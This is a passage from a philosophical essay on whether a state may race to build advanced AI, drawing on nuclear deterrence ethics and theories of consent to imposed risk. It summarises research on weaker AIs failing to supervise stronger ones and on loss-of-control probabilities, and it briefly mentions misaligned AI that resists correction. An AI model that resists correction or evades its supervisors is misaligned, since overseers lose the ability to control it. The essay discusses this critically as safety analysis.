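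Häggström notices a similarity between LA-602 and OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI concluded that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, but that further research was needed to understand these risks fully. The physicists also asked for more work, but they had already calculated a wide margin of safety at any temperature they could reach. OpenAI had test results for one model, which are weak evidence about the next one.

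In May 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed that AI companies calculate the probability that people will lose control of a highly advanced AI. He called this the Compton constant and estimated it at about 90 per cent. He told the *Guardian* that it was not enough for companies to say they felt good about the risk. He hoped that if several companies calculated the figure and agreed, governments would find the political will for shared safety rules.

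Tegmark and three colleagues had studied part of the problem in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), which examines whether a weaker AI can supervise a stronger one. They had models compete in four games, including a debate and a search for flaws deliberately hidden in computer code, and rated them with the Elo system used for chess players. They then modelled a chain in which each AI supervises a slightly stronger one. In chess, a player rated 400 points higher than an opponent would win about ten points for every one the opponent won. With that gap between the first supervisor and the strongest system, supervision succeeded about 52 per cent of the time in the debate and between 9 and 14 per cent in the other games.

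These results are a reason to worry about plans that rely on AI to supervise AI, but they aren't a calculation like the one in LA-602. The researchers fitted curves to games between existing models and extended them to systems that nobody has built, which might behave quite differently. Developers might also have other safeguards, or might choose not to build the system. If companies with different assumptions each calculated a constant, their figures might differ as much as today's expert estimates do, and a precise-looking number from a company with a product to sell could mislead people more than an admission of ignorance would. The proposal would still be useful if it forced developers to publish their assumptions, so that outsiders could check them as Bethe checked Teller's.

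In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), Ord warns against relying too heavily on the bomb's history as a guide, comparing it to another traveller's account of a journey in a nearby land. He hoped that new technologies such as AI would avoid the bomb's arms race, because the world was not on the brink of total war and companies might do more of the work than governments. Companies do build AI, but the US and China both refuse to slow down, so that hope looks weaker in 2026 than it did in 2022.

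Even a reliable Compton constant would not show whether a risk was acceptable without a limit to compare it with. The earlier example, in which China would dominate only Americans, gave a limit of 0.04 percentage points. That is more than 100 times the limit Buck attributed to Compton, who was weighing the risk against the chance of a Nazi victory.

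## What did the debate over nuclear deterrence conclude?

Compton had to weigh the end of mankind against Nazi rule while building a single weapon. After 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, American leaders faced much the same choice every year. Nuclear deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons, and it works only if the enemy thinks the threat might be carried out. A state that relies on it maintains a risk of general destruction to keep a rival from dominating it. A state that races to build AI does something similar if racing makes a loss of control more likely.

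Philosophers, churches and governments argued throughout the Cold War about whether nuclear deterrence was right, and never agreed. Neither superpower disarmed unilaterally. But by the 1980s some of the most careful defenders of deterrence accepted it only on conditions, above all that states should make it less dangerous over time.

### Survival or freedom

In early 1958 the British philosopher Bertrand Russell helped to launch the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. He preferred negotiation, and in *Bertrand Russell on Negotiations* (1958) he proposed an immediate agreement to end nuclear tests. He had also called for an end to the production of nuclear weapons, by Britain alone if necessary. If the Soviet Union refused to disarm, he thought the West should disarm anyway, even if communists then ruled the world. He expected their rule to be horrible but, unlike extinction, not permanent.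 Genghis Khan had been as bad as Stalin, he said, yet his grandson Kublai was a civilised ruler.

Critics thought Russell valued survival too highly. *The Quick and the Dead*, an essay of the time, described the campaigners as arguing for "life" at all costs. The American philosopher Sidney Hook debated Russell in *The New Leader* between April and July 1958 and developed his case in a later essay (Hook 1962). He thought it absurd to say that the West had to choose between nuclear war and surrender, since it had so far avoided both. He argued that the balance of terror might last until governments agreed to disarm under inspection, and that if the West disarmed alone, it could end up "both Red and Dead".

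Hook also doubted that people could resist after surrendering. A communist government with the only nuclear weapons could order a community to hand over its resistance fighters or be destroyed. Anyone who had disarmed to avoid destruction would have the same reason to obey. Aschenbrenner similarly fears that a dictator with powerful AI could never be overthrown. The end of Soviet rule in eastern Europe in 1989 supports Russell, but the Soviet Union always had powerful rivals, and Hook was describing a world without any.

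Karl Jaspers, a German philosopher, came closer to saying that freedom could be worth the risk of extinction. He and his wife had escaped deportation to a concentration camp by a matter of weeks. In a 1958 book, published in English as *The Future of Mankind*, he wrote that the only danger equal to the atom bomb was total rule, which goes beyond ordinary dictatorship and uses terror to destroy all freedom and dignity. Because total rule threatened to make life not worth living, he held that it could be right to risk mankind's existence to prevent it. He hoped that states would never have to make this choice and, as Andren explains, looked to treaties and shared institutions that would limit their sovereignty.

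Jaspers's view depends on the belief that life under total rule would not be worth living, and it lets people who believe this stake the lives of those who don't. McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, pointed out that this shows little respect for liberty. People who preferred death to Soviet rule could still choose it if the Soviet Union won, but a nuclear war would leave no choice to the people it killed who would rather have lived.

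### Schell's refusal to gamble

In 1957 the German philosopher Günther Anders wrote in *Commandments in the Atomic Age* that killing everyone alive would also destroy the past, because what had been would die with them. In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), the American journalist Jonathan Schell made extinction the centre of his case against nuclear weapons. He accepted that a nuclear war might never happen and that humanity might survive one, since the superpowers might not use all their weapons and the effects on the ozone layer and food crops might be moderate. But nobody could rule extinction out, and he thought that was enough to settle the moral question.

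Schell argued that extinction differs from every other risk because it would end every human purpose, whereas when some people lose a war or a fortune, others can carry on. He called the stake infinite, and since a fraction of infinity is still infinity, he concluded that "we have no right to gamble" and that people should act as though they knew a nuclear war would end the species. On this view, no generation may risk all of human history for its own affairs, and a single government, which represents only part of a generation, has even less right to do so.

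Taken literally, this argument proves too much, as Jonas's rule does. It implies that a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction is as bad as an even chance, so nobody would have a reason to prefer the safer policy. Disarmament wouldn't reduce the chance to zero either, because, as Schell himself explained, people could rebuild the weapons as long as they understood the physics, even if they had burned the blueprints.

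Schell's argument works better as a rule of priority: governments would first reduce the chance of extinction, and consider freedom and power only when choosing between equally safe policies. A government could then race to build AI only if racing did not make extinction more likely. Even this rule is probably too strict for tiny risks. But Schell was right that a 2 per cent chance of extinction differs in kind from the risks that governments run every day.

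### Choosing without reliable probabilities

By the 1980s most people in the debate agreed that nobody could sensibly fight a nuclear war. Anthony Kenny, a British philosopher, set out the remaining disagreement in *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985). Some concluded that states should get rid of weapons they could never sanely use, and others that keeping them was the only safe way to prevent nuclear war.

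Gregory Kavka thought deterrence carried a smaller risk of the greater disaster, nuclear war, while disarming alone carried a greater risk of the lesser disaster, Soviet domination. Comparing expected values was little help because nobody had reliable figures. Another rule, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but it would have a state disarm to avoid even the remotest chance of war.

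Kavka proposed the disaster avoidance principle instead. It applies when people can't put reliable numbers on the outcomes or their probabilities but can confidently rank them. He argued that it is then rational to choose the option least likely to lead to any of the disasters, and he thought this favoured deterrence.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chances over 30 years were as follows.

| Policy | Nuclear war | Soviet domination | Either disaster |
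|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| Disarming alone | 0.5% | 10% | 10.5% |

Someone who follows Kavka's principle would choose deterrence, because it carries a 3 per cent chance of disaster rather than 10.5 per cent. Someone who compares expected harms would choose disarmament if nuclear war were more than six times as bad as Soviet domination. Kavka's principle leaves out how much worse one disaster is than the other, which is reasonable when they are comparably bad but not when one is far worse. Few people would accept a 1 per cent chance of dying to avoid a 2 per cent chance of losing a finger, even if they counted both as disasters.

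McMahan found a gap in Kavka's reasoning. Kavka assumed that nuclear war was less likely under deterrence than domination would be under disarmament. But both policies carry some chance of both disasters, so this does not show that deterrence is safer overall. If the chance of domination after disarming were 2.2 per cent instead of 10, Kavka's assumption would still hold, but the total chance of disaster would be 2.7 per cent under disarmament and 3 per cent under deterrence. Kavka also had to assume that war after disarmament was at least as likely as domination under deterrence. McMahan doubted this, partly because supporters of deterrence kept warning that small weaknesses in the American arsenal could let the Soviet Union force a surrender.

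Douglas Lackey, an American philosopher, thought people could estimate the consequences well enough to compare them. He argued in 1982 that if the United States disarmed alone, any nuclear attack would be one-sided and would kill far fewer people than a war in which both sides fired. Unlike Kavka, he took into account how large each disaster would be. Kavka objected that a country that couldn't retaliate might be much more likely to suffer an attack or a threat of one. Japan, the only country that has suffered a nuclear attack in war, had no nuclear weapons.

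Robert Goodin, a political philosopher, trusted probability estimates even less than Kavka did, but drew the opposite conclusion. In 1985 he argued that states should try to make catastrophe impossible instead of relying on a belief that it is improbable. If one superpower had no nuclear weapons, the two could not fight a full nuclear war. This argument is weaker for AI, because one state holding back does not make misaligned AI impossible while others keep developing AI.

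There are good reasons to mistrust the estimates. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* reports that estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty. It also finds that people often don't know whether a change such as cutting arsenals would raise or lower the risk. If so, they can't be confident even about the rankings, which is a problem for Kavka too.

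Hellman thinks an estimate of the risk that deterrence fails can be useful even if it is wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. If deterrence had a one in 100 million chance of failing each year, the chance over a century would be about one in a million. At 1 per cent a year, it would be about 63 per cent. A government does not need a precise figure to see that it should treat these two cases differently.

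Kavka's principle may be the best argument available to a state that wants to race to build AI but admits that it doesn't know the odds. In the earlier example, racing lowers the chance of Chinese dominance by 10 percentage points and raises the chance of catastrophe by two, so an American's chance of some disaster falls by eight points. But if China would dominate only Americans, racing would raise a Kenyan's chance of disaster by two points, so a Kenyan who followed the principle would object to racing even though an American who followed it would race.

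### McMahan's case for disarmament

McMahan argued that a policy is better if it reduces the chance of a very bad outcome, even if it raises the chance of a much less bad one by about the same amount. He thought nuclear war would be worse than Soviet domination for Americans and their allies, for people elsewhere and for future generations. He also thought that if the United States unilaterally gave up its nuclear weapons but kept strong conventional forces, nuclear war would become less likely, and Soviet domination would become more likely by about the same amount at most. He concluded that disarming was better than the deterrence policy of the time. He left open whether keeping a small arsenal only to deter a nuclear attack would be better still.

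Much of this depends on how dangerous deterrence was. McMahan pointed to false alarms, the spread of nuclear weapons, and the fear and hatred that each side's threats encouraged. He also described a research race in which each side felt it had to continue in case the other made a decisive discovery first, often with results that made both less safe. For example, early work on missile defences led to missiles that carried several warheads, which made each side fear a first strike.

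McMahan admitted that disarming might make nuclear blackmail much more likely, and that nobody could say by how much. But he thought blackmail would also cause the Soviet Union serious problems. The United States could rebuild its weapons, frightened countries could build their own, and Soviet troops would struggle to control a large and hostile population. These obstacles might not stop a dictator with the AI that Aschenbrenner imagines, so the case for restraint on AI can't simply rely on this part of McMahan's argument.

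McMahan also considered the objection that people who never exist lose nothing, whereas people born under Soviet rule would suffer from it. He answered with an argument from the philosopher Derek Parfit. If the Soviet Union ruled the world, different couples would meet and have children at different times. After a few generations, everyone alive would be someone who would otherwise never have been born. If their lives were worth living, Soviet rule could not have made them worse off. The reason to spare future people from it must therefore concern what kind of world there is, not harm to particular people. McMahan thought that, on those grounds, it mattered more that future people exist at all than that they live free of Soviet rule.

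He gave other reasons to care whether future people exist. Present lives would lose much of their meaning if nobody came afterwards, and human culture would stop developing. He also argued that if it is wrong to create a person whose life will be miserable, there must be some reason to create people whose lives will be good. His conclusion depends on future lives being worth living and on Soviet domination ending one day, as he expected.

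McMahan thought people in uninvolved countries had little to gain from deterrence. Many already lived under harsh governments, some of them American clients, and he asked whether it was better to have been a dissident in Iran under the Shah than in Poland under communism. For such people, Soviet domination might have been no worse than what they had, whereas a nuclear war might have killed most of them. A defender of deterrence could say that he underrated how much worse a world without any free countries would be. Still, American leaders could not assume that everyone shared their fear of Soviet domination.

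### Acceptance on conditions

The Catholic bishops of the United States took a middle position in *The Challenge of Peace*, a letter published in May 1983. They condemned attacks on civilians and saw no situation in which a state could justify using nuclear weapons first. Yet they gave deterrence a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance". They held that a state could keep nuclear weapons only to stop others from using them, and only as a step towards disarmament. It could have enough to deter an enemy but should not seek superiority.

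The bishops and Schell agreed about how terrible a nuclear war would be, but unlike Schell, the bishops thought a state could hold the weapons for a limited time while it worked to get rid of them. Such acceptance can end, and in November 2017, 34 years after the letter, Pope Francis condemned possessing nuclear weapons as well as threatening to use them. If the same conditions applied to AI, a government could perhaps keep pace with a rival while it sought an agreement, but it could not race for a decisive lead.

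Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist who had worked on nuclear policy in the Carter administration, also defended a conditional form of deterrence, first in 1986. *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* (Nye, 2023) restated the case after Russia had invaded Ukraine. Nye compares nuclear weapons to a crystal ball that shows leaders what war would bring. Europe's leaders might not have gone to war in 1914 if they could have seen tens of millions dead and their own thrones lost. But this foresight can fail, and weapons that are easier to use may deter better but are also more dangerous.

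His conditions are that states defend themselves and their allies but don't wage crusades, never treat nuclear weapons as normal, limit harm to innocent people, reduce the risk of war now and rely less on the weapons over time. He thinks the present generation owes later ones roughly equal access to life and liberty, which requires a high chance of survival but not zero risk.

Nye rejects the view that nuclear war must come eventually if states keep taking the risk. Coin flips are independent, but one crisis affects the next. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and one in two, and Nye thinks the fright made war less likely in 1963. He cites a calculation by the physicist Richard Garwin. If the chance of war is 1 per cent this year and falls each year to 80 per cent of what it was the year before, the total for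 all time is

1% + 0.8% + 0.64% + … = 1% ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5%

Nye says people can live moral lives with that probability. But his case depends on the risk continuing to fall, and there is little sign that the risk from AI is falling, since new systems keep becoming more capable.

Joan Rohlfing of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear dangers, argues in *The Myth of “Just” Nuclear Deterrence* (2023) that Nye's conditions can't be met. She says a threat is credible only if a state builds the weapons and its troops plan and rehearse nuclear war, which means treating the weapons as normal. Officials see steps that would reduce the danger, such as taking missiles off high alert, as weakening deterrence. Leaders may have only minutes to judge a warning that could be false, and deterrence doesn't prevent accidents. Rohlfing accepts some risk but wants a world where a failure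 can't end civilisation.

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which supporters of deterrence count in its favour. Weiner (2023) contrasts their view that calm judgment and technical safeguards prevented nuclear war with that of Benoît Pelopidas, who argues that the world has also been lucky. It is hard to tell from the record how much was luck. Even if the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent in every year since 1949, there would have been a 46 per cent chance of reaching 2026 without one. Conditions have also changed. *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence* notes that the United States now faces two powerful rivals, Russia and China, as well as North Korea, whose arsenal is small and highly vulnerable.

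### The complaint of countries without the bomb

Most countries have never had nuclear weapons, but a large nuclear war could starve people in all of them. In 2013 and 2014 Norway, Mexico and Austria held conferences on the humanitarian effects. Experts there concluded that no country or organisation was likely to cope with the immediate emergency after a single explosion. These conferences led to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt in July 2017. The treaty bans its members from possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, so they can't practise nuclear deterrence.

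Members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) object to the risk itself, even if war never comes. In March 2025 they declared that deterrence rests on a nuclear risk that threatens everyone's survival, according to MeteoWeb's *La riunione del TPNW respinge le armi e mette in discussione la deterrenza nucleare* (2025). They added that the weapons endanger all states, including those that firmly oppose deterrence. Kazakhstan, which chaired the meeting, has also been harmed directly. Its deputy foreign minister recalled the more than 450 nuclear tests his country had endured, The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Leads Global Push for Nuclear Disarmament in New York* (2025) reports.

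The United States, Britain and France replied in 2017 that they would never join the treaty banning nuclear weapons, arguing that deterrence had been essential to keeping the peace in Europe and North Asia for more than 70 years. This argument is serious, since another world war would have hurt neutral countries too. Nye also argues that American protection of allies such as Japan discourages them from building their own bombs. If he is right, some bystanders are safer because other states keep nuclear weapons.

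But this argument is hard to limit to the states that already have nuclear weapons. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a lecture on deterrence, asks why anyone should worry about their spread if they keep the peace. Nye answers that more owners would mean more accidents, and that some regions have more coups and weaker control over their armed forces. These are good reasons to oppose the spread, but opposing it means that states with bombs ask everyone else to go without protection they consider essential for themselves. Allies have at least agreed to this arrangement, but Kenyans haven't, and the fact that they might benefit doesn't show that they accepted the risk.

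The treaty's first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026. UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026) reports that 75 states have joined and 26 more have signed. None of these states has nuclear weapons. The world still has more than 12,000 warheads, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals expired in February. Bystander states have agreed on a prohibition but have not changed the policy of any state that endangers them.

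South Africa is chairing the conference, and its foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, rejected the claim that rising tensions justify delaying disarmament, according to Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026). He said South Africa was the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then voluntarily destroyed them. But it had far less to fear from its neighbours than the United States had from the Soviet Union, so its choice does not show that a superpower could safely do the same.

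### How far the comparison holds for AI

South Africa dismantled its nuclear bombs, and the superpowers cut the world's arsenals from about 50,000 warheads to about 13,000, by Nye's figures, after deciding that they had too many. Unlike a bomb, the worst kind of misaligned AI would resist correction, so a government that realised its mistake might be unable to reverse it. Governments could still stop before building such a system, but they could not unlearn how to build one, as Schell said of the bomb.

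Leaders also understand the danger from nuclear weapons better than the danger from AI. Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed what one bomb could do, and since then two hostile governments have generally known that a nuclear war would ruin both of them. Nobody has seen a severe loss of control over AI, and officials disagree about whether it can happen. Deterrence has kept the same basic form for decades, which has given governments time to learn from crises, set up hotlines and hide weapons in submarines, whereas in an AI race the systems change every few months.

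A nuclear war normally requires someone to decide to fire. In September 1983 a Soviet computer reported five incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm. A misaligned AI could cause a disaster without any such decision, and there might be no officer in a position to stop it. This difference may shrink if states rely more on computers in nuclear command. Governments and campaigners raised the danger of AI in nuclear command systems at the 2026 TPNW Review Conference, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*.

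The danger of nuclear war is part of how deterrence protects a state, because the enemy holds back for fear of it. Kavka, in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), asked whether a state may intend a retaliation that would be wrong to carry out, if the intention prevents an attack and nobody is hurt. His puzzle doesn't arise for misalignment risk, which deters nobody and which a state racing to build AI would gladly be rid of. Critics accuse nuclear powers of holding other people hostage, and the racing state's officials can fairly say that they don't do this. But they can't say that the danger itself protects anybody, so they have less excuse for not removing as much of it as they can.

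Two differences may favour the racing state. A nuclear war could kill billions of people, though most scientists in McMahan's day thought it would probably not cause extinction, whereas some AI experts think extinction from AI is very unlikely. Deterrence also creates a risk that lasts as long as the weapons do, whereas researchers might one day solve the alignment problem and end the danger. A defender of racing could therefore call it one short gamble instead of an endless series, but this would be a good reply only if the winner could stop once it was ahead.

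When Russell asked the West to disarm, he was asking it to give up weapons that the Soviet Union already had and might keep. No state has superintelligence today, so a government that agreed not to build it would not give up a weapon it relied on. If its rival also held back, neither would be at the other's mercy. The government would still have to worry about secret work by the rival, which is harder to detect than a nuclear test, but it would be safer than a country that had given up its only defence against an existing arsenal.

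## Must those who bear the risk consent?

People in Kenya and Bolivia could object to an AI race simply because nobody asked them, without judging how likely it is to end in disaster. Häggström makes this complaint against AI companies. In his analogy, a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening drawbridge at least asks his passengers, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking. People outside a racing state can make the same complaint about its government.

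People put at risk without their consent can object even if nobody gets hurt. In December 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, threw rocks at self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. One of the cars had nearly hit Mr O'Polka's ten-year-old son, and O'Polka's wife said, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test." In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) think the testers wronged the family even though the car missed the boy.

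### The veto problem

If nobody may endanger you without your permission, you can stop anyone from driving in your town. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, adds that your neighbour can stop you from burning coal, because the smoke is bad for his health. Everyone could block everyone else, creating what he calls a "society of stalemates".

Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), asked how small a chance of violating someone's rights is itself a violation. One answer is to set a threshold, so that only risks above, say, one in a million count. Nozick thought this fitted badly with a belief in rights. If stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, it is unclear why tiny probabilities of harm should be exempt. Hansson replies that a small chance of a great harm differs from a small harm, but he agrees that a theory of rights offers no way to choose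 the threshold.

This difficulty does little to help a state that adds a large risk. Hansson reports that people who propose a level at which a deadly risk should cause concern usually choose one in 100,000 or one in a million, and hardly ever go above one in 10,000. He claims only that people tend to accept these levels, not that they are right. An added risk of 2 percentage points is 200 times one in 10,000, so it is above the threshold even if we don't know exactly where the threshold lies.

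Rights theorists can instead let people impose risks on condition that they compensate anyone they harm. In *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016), Sune Holm finds serious practical problems with both thresholds and compensation. Extinction would leave nobody to compensate. In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition* (2024), Martin Smith considers what normally happens as well as probability. When a careful driver kills someone, something abnormal must have gone wrong. This approach is hard to apply to superintelligence, because nobody has built one and so nobody knows what normally happens.

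In "Imposing Risk" (1985), Judith Jarvis Thomson calls a risk that never turns into harm a "pure risk" and asks what is wrong with imposing one. Hansson takes from her the point that risks do not just exist, because people take them, run them or impose them on others. It matters morally whether a man risks his own life or yours to make his fortune. A woman in Nairobi who rides a motorcycle taxi to work chooses that danger but not the danger from an American AI laboratory, even though the first may be greater.

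Suppose a friend plays Russian roulette on you while you are asleep. The gun doesn't fire and you never find out. Some philosophers say this wrongs you because the risk is itself a harm, a view Maheshwari (2021) examines in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*. But it is hard to say how you are worse off. John Oberdiek has a better explanation, which Maheshwari and Nyholm describe. He compares imposing a risk to laying death traps in someone's path. Even if you never step on one, whoever laid them has closed off some of your safe routes and made a decision about your life that was yours to make.

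Hansson therefore holds that everyone has a right not to be endangered by others, but that good enough reasons can override it. The theories of consent are attempts to identify those reasons.

### Asking people, or guessing from what they do

In medicine, informed consent means that a doctor explains an operation and the patient can refuse it. Häggström thinks this doesn't transfer to technologies that affect a whole society. If each person could veto a technology, the technological progress that has made people richer would have stopped. If a majority decides instead, some people bear a risk they rejected, and he cites Hansson's view that this no longer deserves to be called informed consent.

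He thinks AI companies may go ahead only with the collective consent of the population, given in democratic elections where AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters understand it. In August 2025 he saw none of this. An elected government has a better claim to speak for the public than a company does, but even in an American election of the kind he describes, only Americans could vote.

People do not consent to a state's AI race just by using AI. A Kenyan student who uses an American chatbot for her homework has accepted that it may get a date wrong, but not that the United States may race to build superintelligence. In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong uses the term implied consent for inferring what people accept from what they did in a similar situation. He points out that this inference assumes someone can measure both risks and show that they are alike.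 It also assumes that people apply the same values when they buy things as they do in politics, and that these values don't change. And the experts who make the inference end up making the real decision.

### Would a Kenyan or a Bolivian have reason to agree?

Hypothetical consent avoids the practical problems because it concerns what people would accept under suitable conditions. Suppose that racing adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk that AI kills everyone. Suppose also, as in the earlier examples, that racing lowers the chance of Chinese dominance by 10 points and that dominance is a tenth as bad as death. The table converts each person's gains and losses into equivalent changes in the risk of death, in percentage points.

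| Person | Security | Added AI risk | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American | +1.0 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| A Kenyan or Bolivian, if China would dominate everyone and the alternative is American dominance, half as bad | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| A Kenyan or Bolivian, if China would dominate only Americans | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| A Chinese citizen, if racing makes American dominance 10 points more likely and only that would harm her | −1.0 | −0.2 | −1.2 |

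A Bolivian therefore has reason to accept a small added risk if she believes China would otherwise rule Bolivia and treat it much worse than Americans would. If she thinks foreigners will write her country's rules whoever wins, she has almost nothing to gain. If the added risk were 2 percentage points, even the American would lose by racing.

People who agree on these figures may still choose differently. John Rawls argued that people choosing fair principles without knowing their own place in society would guard against the worst outcome, while the economist John Harsanyi thought they would choose the best average outcome. Hansson concludes that nobody has found a rule for risky choices that everyone could be expected to adopt.

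A deeper problem is that hypothetical consent isn't consent. If your neighbour takes your car because you would have lent it to him, he has still taken it without asking. Wong adds that if the agreement gets its force from the fairness of the imagined conditions, one could appeal directly to fairness and leave out the agreement. Hypothetical agreement bears on whether racing is justified to a Bolivian, but it can't make Washington's decision legitimate.

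### Can the racing state answer each person's objection?

T. M. Scanlon judges an act by whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that allowed it, a theory he calls contractualism. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he considers a principle that permits risky projects if the people running them take a certain level of care. Someone badly injured anyway has an obvious reason to reject this principle, but people who benefit from the projects have a reason to reject a stricter one.

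Contractualists disagree about whether to judge people's objections to a policy by their prospects beforehand or by what eventually happens to them. The philosopher Aaron James describes the dilemma in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012). Judging by outcomes makes most public policy hard to justify, since almost any large programme kills somebody, while judging only by prospects may turn the theory into ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

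Johann Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends judging a policy by the prospects it gives each person. In one example, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. The other would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of complete protection, and otherwise fail. About 1,000 children will probably die if doctors use the second vaccine, but it gives every child a better prospect, so doctors can justify it to each of them. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, objects that judging by prospects gives too much weight to whether anyone knows who the victims will be, and prefers to count both the harm people suffer and the risks they have to live with.

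Racing differs from the vaccine if China would dominate only Americans, because Americans would gain from racing and Kenyans would lose. Contractualists usually compare objections one person at a time, which helps the racing state. In the table, the American's objection to holding back is worth 0.8 points and the Kenyan's objection to racing only 0.2. On a strict comparison, the American's objection prevails even though nearly 8 billion people share the Kenyan's position. The expected-value test, which counts them all, set a limit of 0.04 points in this case and would forbid racing.

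Hansson's example of a gas leak supports the same conclusion. A factory can stop the leak by sending in a repairman, who has a 90 per cent chance of dying, or by releasing the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a one in 1,000 chance of dying. Releasing the gas would kill ten people on average, but Hansson thinks it could be rational out of fairness to the repairman. A racing state could say that it, too, is imposing a small risk on many people to spare a few a large one.

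The Kenyan has two good replies. First, she objects that a foreign government is endangering her, while the American objects that her own government has not protected her enough. Most people think the Kenyan's complaint is stronger, even when the risk is smaller. Second, Scanlon's principle excuses only people who take care. A state can't rely on it while refusing to slow down when tests find something dangerous, because slowing down is one of the main ways of taking care.

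### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson develops his own answer by revising a simple rule, which lets a government impose a risk whenever someone gets a greater benefit. This is roughly the expected-value test. Suppose China would dominate only Americans, and racing to prevent that added 0.03 percentage points of risk, just within the test's limit. The gain to Americans would be worth 3.4 million lives, and the expected deaths abroad would be about 2.4 million. Racing would pass the test, although everyone outside the United States would be worse off. Hansson rejects the simple rule because it lets one person's gain justify another person's danger.

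If each person had to benefit from each risk, however, almost all driving would be illegal, since you get nothing from a stranger's trip to the shops. But you do benefit from a system in which everyone may drive. Hansson extends this to exchanges of different risks. You may live near a factory that makes something you never buy, while somebody else breathes the fumes from a distant factory that makes something you do buy. He adds a condition of fairness, because a system could give a protected upper class most of the benefits and leave workers in dangerous jobs only slightly better off than they would be outside society. His final rule is that people may expose someone to a risk only as part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

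A defender of racing could say that Kenyans already belong to such a system. They use vaccines, satellites and software developed abroad, and the countries that invented them also took risks. This is a racing state's best argument from Hansson's rule, and it exposes a weakness in the rule. If the system includes all of modern technology, its benefits are so large that the rule could permit almost any single bad risk. The sensible remedy is to ask whether Kenyans would keep the benefits without the race. They probably would, since selling medicines to Kenya doesn't require racing China.

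States also could not all have the right to race to build advanced AI in the way that all drivers have the right to drive. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations raced and independently added 0.2 percentage points of risk, the chance of catastrophe would be about 32 per cent. Racing states therefore depend on most countries not racing. Kenyans bear the risk from an American race but impose no comparable risk on Americans, so they are not exchanging risks as drivers do.

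### Living at another state's mercy

Maheshwari and Nyholm think Hansson's rule needs another condition, that the risk should not involve domination. They use the word as it is used in the republican tradition of political philosophy. On Philip Pettit's account, one party dominates others when it can interfere in their lives at will and without having to answer for it. An enslaved man with a kind master may do whatever he likes, but he is not free, because the master could change his mind at any time.

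Bystanders in an AI race fit this description closely. They can't impose a similar risk in return, move out of the race's reach, or vote out the officials who decide. Even if the laboratories behave carefully this year, bystanders depend on them to keep doing so. Maheshwari and Nyholm add that dominated people often have to please whoever has power over them. A small country that wants access to advanced chips or models would have a similar reason to keep quiet about their dangers.

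One objection is that throwing a frisbee in a park also puts strangers at slight risk without their consent. Maheshwari and Nyholm say that this may involve a little domination but that the benefits outweigh it. A racing state can claim that preventing Chinese dominance would bring much greater benefits than a game of frisbee. It can also use the theory in its defence, because Chinese rule over Kenya would be domination too.

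That would be a good argument if Kenyans had to choose between the two. But Maheshwari and Nyholm's main remedy is to give people some control over the risks they bear, including a real opportunity to challenge decisions and hold decision-makers to account. A state could accept outside checks on its AI development without letting its rival dominate the world. The checks might slow it down, but it could no longer claim that protecting Kenyans required unchecked power over them.

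### The comparison with solar geoengineering

Häggström regards geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, as perhaps the closest analogy to releasing superhuman AI. In solar geoengineering, one state might spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth. This could reduce the damage from climate change, but it could also affect weather everywhere, and nobody could opt out. The Oxford Principles, a set of guidelines for geoengineering research, ask researchers to notify and consult the people affected and "ideally" obtain their prior informed consent.

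Wong thinks supporters of explicit consent have adopted one view of politics without defending it. Their standard appeals to people who think citizens should take part in decisions directly, but people who prefer representative government may be satisfied if the public would accept the institutions that decide. In 2009 Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer wanted informed consent for geoengineering research. By 2013, in *Political Legitimacy in Decisions about Experiments in Solar Radiation Management*, they had replaced it with decisions by legitimate institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their rights. Callies (2019), in *Institutional Legitimacy and Geoengineering Governance*, also makes legitimate institutions the standard.

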